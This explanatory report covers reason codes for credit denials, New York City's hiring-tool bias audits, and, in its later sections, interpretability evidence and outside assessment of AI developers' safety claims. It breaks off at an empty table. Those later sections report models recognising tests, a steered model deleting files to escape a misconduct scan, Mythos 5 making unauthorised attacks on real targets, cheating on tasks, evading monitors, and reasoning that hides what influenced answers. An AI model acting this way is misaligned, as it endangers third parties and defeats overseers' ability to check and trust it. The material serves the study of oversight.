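American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, the federal rule that sets out the details. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to publish figures on how often their hiring software favours each sex and racial group, but it doesn't entitle rejected candidates to reasons.

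### From attributions to reason codes

A lender that refuses an application normally has 30 days to give its reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Under Regulation B, these must be the specific, principal reasons, so the lender can't just write that the applicant's score was too low. The regulation's official commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

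Lenders usually fill in these letters with reason codes, which are standard phrases linked to the model's inputs. If the model is too complicated to read, the lender can get the codes from a feature attribution:

1. Calculate how far each input moved the applicant's score, compared with a reference group.
2. Discard the inputs that helped the applicant.
3. Add up related inputs, such as several measures of late payment.
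4. Rank the totals and keep the largest, usually no more than four.
5. Replace each one with a standard phrase.

The lender has some discretion at most of these steps. For step 1, the commentary describes two acceptable comparisons for a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants. It can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. As with SHAP, the choice of reference group can change the leading reason, as in this invented case with a pass mark of 100:

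| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, people who just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 30 | 36 | 50 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 34 | 30 |
| Use of credit limit | 28 | 32 | 34 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall is in length of credit history (14 points) when compared with people who just passed, but in payment record (20 points) when compared with all applicants. The letter could list all three factors in this example, but a real model may have dozens of factors for only four places in the letter.

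The lender can also change which reason for denial ranks first by choosing whether to group related measures. If three measures of late payment each lower an applicant's score by 3 points and income lowers it by 5, income ranks first when the measures are treated separately. Grouping them puts late payment first, with a total of 9 points.

### Guidance on complex models

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, addressed these problems in two circulars. In the first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders not to use a model so complex that they couldn't give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. It also said that not understanding their own model was no defence. In a footnote, it warned that lenders must be able to validate any post-hoc explanation they use, which may be impossible for less interpretable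 models.

The second circular, in 2023, dealt mainly with step 5. Regulation B has a sample form listing common reasons for denial, and the CFPB said that lenders couldn't just choose the closest one if it wasn't the real reason. For example, if a model rejected an applicant because of their occupation, "insufficient projected income" would probably not comply.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) lists them among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day and explains how lawyers can still use them in court.

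Lenders must still give reasons for denying credit, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require it. A lender that writes "insufficient income" when the reason was the applicant's occupation is still breaking the law. But the CFPB no longer tells lenders that they must validate their explanation software, and an applicant can't check whether a lender has done so.

### Disparate impact in lending

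Until July 2026, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". A neutral policy, such as scoring applicants by postcode, could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender could defend the policy by showing a legitimate business need, unless a less harmful policy would have met that need equally well. (This is why searches for a fairer model of similar accuracy matter in court.)

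The CFPB has now removed the disparate-impact test from Regulation B. Its final rule was published on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims, a position new to the agency. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposing the change. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

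Borrowers can still sue, and it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, and the Court held in 2015 that this act does allow disparate-impact claims.

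The change makes federal credit regulators rely more on weak evidence. A refusal letter will hardly ever reveal an intent to discriminate, and discrimination through postcodes is hard to find without comparing results between groups. The conditions that Blattner and colleagues propose for a lender's model also depend on a regulator that wants to reduce differences between groups.

### The impact ratio

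New York City requires this kind of comparison for software that helps to select candidates for jobs or promotion. The rules are in the DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. An employer may not use such a tool unless somebody has audited it for bias within the past year. The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

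impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, so this tool just passes. The demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the two rates, is 10 percentage points. If the tool had advanced 20 men and 10 women, the gap would have been the same but the ratio would have been 0.5.

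Many tools score candidates without selecting them. For these tools, the audit replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median, but an employer may set a much higher cut-off. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the top 20 candidates are 16 men and 4 women. The audit ratio would be 1.0, even if an employer interviewed only the top 20 and so selected women at 0.25 times the rate of men.

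Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In one of the DCWP's examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without violating this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

### Who supplies the auditor and the data

The employer chooses the auditor and normally pays her, as plants in Gujarat did under the old system. She must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and she can't work for the employer or the tool's vendor or have a financial interest in either. But she still has a reason to please the employer, who might hire her again next year.

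The employer or the vendor also supplies the data. In another of the DCWP's examples, an employer asks its vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives the auditor records from several employers. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), neither the employer nor the auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's model or training data. Cen and Alur point out that the employer may leave out certain time periods if it discloses the omission.

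Pooled records can hide one employer's results. Suppose a pool contains 5,000 men and 5,000 women, including 50 of each from one employer. That employer's tool selected 25 of its men and 10 of its women, so the women's selection rate was 0.4 times the men's. If the other employers selected half of each group, the pooled ratio is above 0.99, and every employer in the pool can publish it. Pooling can hide differences between jobs in the same way. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study that found tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

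An employer without enough real records may use test data. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 audits, published in 44 reports by November 2024, and found some in which the test data had little to do with real candidates. In one, a random number generator produced the candidates' scores. In another, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

Missing information was much more common. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some candidates was unknown, and the required calculations leave these people out. If x people are missing from the figures, a group's true selection rate must lie between

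selected ÷ (applied + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

where "selected" and "applied" count only the people known to belong to the group. Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, and that 20 other candidates didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the ratio falls to 0.75. If it selected them all, the ratio rises to 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could test this way might really be below 0.8. That assumes the worst case for each group, and the figure was 28% when they assumed that the unknown candidates resembled the known ones.

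### Audits that nobody can find

Wright and colleagues tested compliance in late 2023, a few months after the city began to enforce the law. They asked 155 students to act as job seekers and spend up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website for an audit report and for the notice that tells candidates about the tool. After follow-up emails to employers, the count was:

| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
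|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such tools. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. If two employers use the same software, one may need an audit and the other may not, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

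Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But people in the auditing industry told the researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Suppose that half of 100 audited tools have a low ratio, and that every employer with a good result publishes it but only one in ten with a bad result does. Readers would see 55 audits, five of them bad, and might conclude that about 9% of tools have a low ratio.

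An employer can have a financial reason not to publish a low ratio. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while publishing one could help somebody win a much larger discrimination case. This reason may be weaker now, because the Trump administration is attacking disparate-impact protection in employment too, according to Burrows (2026) in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows formerly chaired the federal agency that enforces the Civil Rights Act at work, and the protection remains in that Act. If employers expect fewer federal cases, they have less to fear from publishing a low ratio, but also less reason to fix the tool.

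By late 2024 more low ratios had appeared, and Gerchick and colleagues found at least one below 0.8 in 53% of audits. A full audit contains 23 ratios and a single low one is enough to count, so the contrast with the earlier result is smaller than it seems. Employers also sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the public record of the old audit.

### Enforcement

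For the first two years, the city mostly waited for complaints and received only two. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the DCWP. The DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

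The DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, according to Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that conducts these bias audits (*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The department promised to use the city's technical experts and to ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

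The agency has since become more aggressive overall. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, a bigger budget and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them. These changes make penalties under Local Law 144 more likely, but this is a law firm's forecast, not a record of cases. Stronger enforcement also wouldn't reach employers that the law exempts. The law firm Fisher Phillips describes proposed state laws that would cover tools even where humans have the main role, and would let applicants sue employers and vendors.

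### Newer state rules

California has separate rules on outcomes and explanations. Its civil rights regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, don't require a bias test, but a court may consider whether an employer ran one, how good it was and how the employer responded to the results. The regulations require employers to keep data from these systems for four years, which makes it harder to discard unfavourable records. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports growing pressure on employers from state regulators.

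From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations require businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions, including hiring, to tell people who ask how the system's logic worked and what result it produced for them. A business can avoid this duty if a human is sufficiently involved in the decision, much as an employer can avoid New York City's law. Most of the data lenders hold on borrowers is also exempt.

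Colorado's 2024 AI law combined the two approaches. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026 while they debated changes, so the original text may not reflect companies' current obligations. Under that text, a company that uses an AI system to refuse somebody a loan or a job must state the principal reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal. It must also assess the system for discrimination every year and give the assessment to the state's attorney general on request. The attorney general could then check whether the reasons the company gives individuals are consistent with how it treats groups.

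## Interpretability findings as evidence that an AI model is safe

Developers of large language models publish system cards, which are reports on the tests they ran before releasing a model. Some now include interpretability evidence, or findings about the model's internal computations. The premises of Bordt and colleagues' argument partly apply to this evidence. A developer that wants to release a model benefits from reassuring findings, and it chooses the tools, the test cases and the results to publish. But unlike a lender's refusal letter, some of this evidence comes from interventional tests.

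### Probes, features and steering

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers it computes on its way to an answer, using examples labelled honest or dishonest, for instance. In the simplest kind, the score is a weighted sum of the activations, a:

score = w · a + b

A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

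a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … (with most of the f's equal to zero)

Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label such as "fictional content". The label is an interpretation and can be wrong.

In steering, researchers add or subtract a direction v while the model is running, and watch what it does:

new a = a − c × v

The strength c determines how far steering moves the activations. The direction can be a feature or the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts. Steering can show that information in the activations affects behaviour, whereas a probe shows only that the information is present.

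Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this chain of thought for signs of misconduct, but it is text the model produces, not a measurement of its internal computations.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The experiment in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* addressed a problem much like Volkswagen's test mode. In 2025 the company gave the model 100 honeypots, invented situations in which it could benefit from misconduct and apparently escape notice. The model never misbehaved, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

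Anthropic selected 14 directions that seemed related to recognising tests. Ten were features with labels like "fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one describing a real scenario. The researchers subtracted each direction in turn and ran the tests again:

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, before steering | Misbehaved, before steering | Misbehaved, after the most effective steering |
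|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one honeypot, the model worked for a company that was about to scan its files for evidence of the model's misconduct. The model normally refused to delete the files, but after steering, it did its routine work and then deleted them.

The honeypot result is unlikely to be due to chance. If steering were equally likely to make behaviour better or worse, the probability of nine changes for the worse and none for the better would be 1 in 512. Trying 14 directions raises the chance of at least one such result to about 3%. The real chance is somewhat higher, because the researchers adjusted the steering strength by trial and error to get the largest effect that didn't garble the model's answers. However, as a control, they subtracted ten random features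 of the same strength, and this produced no misconduct.

It is less certain what the steering changed. Anthropic couldn't rule out that some of the directions combined recognition of tests with ethical behaviour. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning, since the model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which was unusual. An effect under steering also doesn't establish that the same features govern ordinary behaviour. In 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model, the features predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance.

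The experiment suggests that some, though apparently not most, of the model's good behaviour in these tests depended on recognising that they were tests. Even after steering, the model misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11% of honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, makes a similar argument from behaviour alone, pointing out that the model also improved in situations that could easily have occurred in real use, where it had no way to tell that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, was more cautious and couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the low rates of deception it found (Fortune, 2025).

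Anthropic published the 8–9% figure even though it had an interest in a cleaner result. The figure is therefore more credible than a reassuring one from Anthropic would be, because a developer that selected its results to suit itself would probably have left it out.

### Two sources of bias

An auditor reviewing a lender's explanation has to worry about the lender's motives. Language models add another concern, because a model may behave differently when tested even if its developer is completely honest.

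Suppose, with invented figures, that a safe model never misbehaves, while a dangerous one misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios it treats as real and in none that it recognises as tests. Each model faces 100 scenarios, and neither misbehaves:

| Scenarios the dangerous model recognises | Chance that it passes all 100 | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 0.01% | Over 37,000 |
| 80 | 12% | 8.2 |
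| 98 | 81% | 1.2 |
| All | 100% | 1.0 |

If a model says it is being tested in 80 of 100 test scenarios, the value of the results depends on whether it also recognised the other 20 as tests without saying so. This is hard to determine by querying the model, which is one of the better arguments for examining its internals.

Evaluation awareness has become more common since 2025. Anthropic reported that the internal representations of its later model Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on behaviour so far. In Mythos 5, a more capable model, it found significant evaluation awareness that the model did not always put into words. It also reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that the model's internal states indicated it was aware at the time that they were transgressive. Publishing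 this finding also suggests that Anthropic was not looking only for reassurance.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies mainly on behaviour and written reasoning. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with either Astra or its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, taking the final turn. An automated monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model expressed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but awareness that the models didn't express still could.

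In Apollo Research's tests, Astra's outputs expressed awareness in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. In the terms of the table above, Apollo thought the likelihood ratio might be close to 1.

### Several explanations of one mechanism

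A lender can choose between attributions because no fact about the model makes one of them correct. Mechanistic explanations, which describe the internal steps that produce an answer, can have the same problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. They found that different parts of the same network could each reproduce its behaviour, a single part could have several valid interpretations, and several different algorithms could match the network's internal states.

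The result comes from tiny networks, and nobody can search a large language model as exhaustively, but it shows that an explanation can pass the usual tests without being the only correct one. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets researchers predict and control what the model does. That standard is reasonable for the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, because a regulator needs to know whether the model behaves worse when it fails to recognise a test, and several accounts of the mechanism could lead to the same answer.

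Feature labels are weaker evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to untrained language models with random parameters. The resulting features scored about as well on automated measures of interpretability as features from trained models. A feature labeled "deception" may therefore have little to do with anything the model learned. Similarly, SHAP gave similar explanations for a regression trained on real labels and one trained on random labels. A feature label needs support from another test, such as steering.

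Interpretability findings can also depend on the tool used. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that simple probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on sparse-autoencoder features, especially for unfamiliar kinds of request. A developer that ran both could report only the more convenient result.

A newer tool puts activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in English and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Both models were rewarded according to how accurate the reconstruction was. Using the tool, they found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test without mentioning it.

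These descriptions are post-hoc explanations from a separate model. They have a safeguard that a refusal letter lacks, because a description that contained nothing about the activation would be useless for reconstructing it. The safeguard is incomplete because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. Two descriptions that a person would read quite differently might allow equally good reconstructions. The researchers therefore also checked their case studies in other ways, including with different interpretability tools and changes to the prompts.

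### Thresholds, examples and missing results

Someone has to decide how strong an internal signal must be before it counts as evidence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two releases, from November 2026, share an underlying model but have different safeguards. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected the awareness to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, released two months earlier.

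Whether the 43% figure is alarming or harmless depends on how evaluation awareness affected the model's behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this effect. A model that refuses to commit fraud because it suspects a test would count towards the 43%, and so would one that carries out a harmful order because it assumes nobody will be hurt.

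An outsider soon measured one such effect without access to the model's internals. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. With an added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark for measuring behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this line because it was the most telling of the changes tried in an earlier post. The line may also have worked as a hint to behave well. Still, the experiment measured the effect of a direct intervention, which counting transcripts does not do.

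Sometimes the developer leaves out the results themselves. Earlier Anthropic cards had reported on scenarios in which a model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame somebody for a crime. In the Claude Haiku 4.5 card, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company declined to give full results because the model had so often recognised the scenarios as tests. That is a sensible reason to distrust the results, but readers could have discounted them on their own if Anthropic had published them, and a developer with worse results could give the same reason for withholding them.

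Developers also decide which results would count as worrying, and do not always announce this beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that scores on Anthropic's tests for biological risk keep rising without a clear statement of which score would have triggered the next level of precautions. The same complaint would apply to a steering experiment. If the developer states in advance which directions and strengths it will try, and what rate of misconduct would delay the release, it can't redefine success after seeing the results.

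System cards can change after publication too. OpenAI revised the Astra card six days after releasing it, adding a statement that an absence of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings, and removing a chart it thought confusing. OpenAI lists these changes at the top of the card, so readers know about them, unlike readers of the New York hiring audits that employers replaced at the same web address.

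### What written reasoning leaves out

A model's written reasoning looks like the explanation that a refused loan applicant wants, in that it sets out considerations in order and ends with the answer. To find out whether it includes what actually influenced the answer, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) ran an interventional test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*:

1. They asked a model a multiple-choice question.
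2. They asked it again with a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen it.
3. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that did not mention the hint was therefore weak evidence that the model had not used it.

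OpenAI found a similar failure in Astra in 2026. Adding a patient's opinion to one set of health questions shifted the model's answers, but its reasoning often seemed to justify them independently, which made the influence hard to detect. On average across such tests, OpenAI found Astra's reasoning less informative than Sol's, mainly because it was shorter and sometimes almost empty. The difference mostly disappeared when the researchers compared reasoning of similar length, though not in the health questions.

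Astra can also control its reasoning much better than Sol or the older GPT-5.5. Researchers asked the models to solve problems while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to.

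This complicates the favourable comparison between Astra and Sol. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol based on the models' reasoning, so less informative reasoning could lower the count without any improvement in conduct. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because other tests measured actions. Sol attacked a forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts at very difficult hacking problems, and Astra never did. Both models often reasoned about how that test worked, which weakens its evidence, but Astra's shorter reasoning can't explain the absence of attacks.

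Reasoning can also be misleading when it is long and detailed. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5's hacking abilities on a simulated network with internet access left on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one of those nine, it attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on.

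Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. An investigator who accepted the model's reasoning would have concluded that it had made an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

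Evaluation awareness therefore weakens evidence of good behaviour more than evidence of bad behaviour. A model that recognises a test and behaves well may not behave the same way in real use. Bad behaviour still counts even if the model claims to recognise a test, because the claim may be wrong, as it was in July.

### Failing to find a dangerous mechanism

Developers want to show that a model has no hidden tendency to do serious harm. Steering can provide good evidence that a mechanism exists, because altering the mechanism changes the model's behaviour. When a search finds no harmful tendency, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed.

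The best way to estimate the chance that a search would find a fault is to plant faults and look for them. In *AuditBench*, an AI agent with tools for reading or altering activations found the hidden behaviour 47% of the time in the easiest group of models. If such a search also raises a false alarm for 5% of safe models, a clean result is about 1.8 times as likely for a safe model as for a faulty one (0.95 ÷ 0.53). That result would raise the probability that a model is safe from 50% to 64%. This ratio could be lower for real dangers, because researchers design planted faults to be findable, and a fault that emerges in training may take a form nobody expected.

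Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current tools capture only part of what happens inside a model, and that researchers cannot show that the rest is harmless. He argued that this problem will persist, because better tools may still leave errors that are hard to find, and advanced models might learn to keep their internal states from revealing much. A few weeks earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had been more hopeful and set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

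Nanda still thinks developers should use interpretability. He thinks behavioural tests are unreliable too, and wants developers to combine several imperfect methods so that a model has to get past all of them. The benefit depends on the methods failing for different reasons. If three methods each miss 20% of dangerous models independently, together they miss 0.8%. If dangerous models defeat all three by recognising that they are being tested, the combination may still miss close to 20%. Interpretability is useful here because it can detect that recognition, as it did in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, whereas the same recognition can make both behavioural tests and written reasoning misleading.

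Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that an unknown, severe and pervasive fault in its models is very unlikely. It bases this on four arguments, which concern its assessment of the models' alignment, experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and the training the models received. It argues separately that monitoring should limit the harm if such a fault exists anyway. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

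The same report raised Anthropic's overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low. The evidence that changed the rating was a record of what models had done, which anyone with the logs could check without interpreting activations.

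An outside auditor can't check most interpretability findings from a system card, because she would need the weights to repeat them. But access wouldn't make the findings redundant, as Bordt and colleagues argue it does for a lender's explanations. Someone with the weights could start from Anthropic's 14 directions, try other strengths and add scenarios that the company hadn't chosen. Her results could contradict the company's, which is more than she could achieve by recalculating a feature attribution. (The terms on which outsiders get such access, and what they may publish, come up in "Who checks the evidence that AI developers supply".)

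## Who checks the evidence that AI developers supply

Anthropic and OpenAI run most of the tests reported in their system cards, and they make money from the models they release. Their findings may be honest, but a developer with an unsafe model could use its control over the tests to produce a reassuring report.

An outside assessor helps only as far as she can act without the developer's consent. Five powers matter most:

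1. choosing the question
2. reaching the model, including versions the public can't use
3. seeing unfavourable results as well as favourable ones
4. publishing without the developer's approval
5. keeping her pay and her access whatever she finds

An assessor who lacks one of these may get little use from the others. If she can publish anything but sees only the successful tests, her report will be accurate about those tests but will leave out any that failed.

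The fifth power matters even if every assessor is honest. Suppose two assessors each clear 95% of safe models, but the strict one clears 20% of unsafe models and the lenient one clears 80%. A safe model is then 4.75 times as likely as an unsafe one to get a clean report from the strict assessor, but only about 1.2 times as likely to get one from the lenient assessor. A developer that can replace its assessor after a bad report will tend to end up with the lenient one.

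### METR's work at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and reviews what developers claim about them. In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of access as employees. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, in a pledge quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Anthropic announced in October that this access had begun, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

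METR was already assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

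Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because, according to the report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly where, which a developer's own system card need not reveal.

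The assessment also shows what private access can add. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was defensible, as is a lender's choice of one true counterfactual among many, but nobody without the private version could have seen what it left out.

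In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR didn't have all five powers. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models, though Brinsa notes that METR never asked to. One member of the team discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access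 to companies.

METR has nevertheless published unfavourable findings. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but found that the report didn't adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as negative. METR also reviewed a revised version, but recommended that people read its review of the original.

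These reviews are evidence that METR doesn't simply approve what it receives. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if METR found a model too dangerous to release, because in both cases it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Publishing criticism alongside that conclusion does a developer fairly little harm.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also states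 that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The table compares METR's assessment at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI pilots. The terms for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from the documents Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Power | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
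|---|---|---|---|
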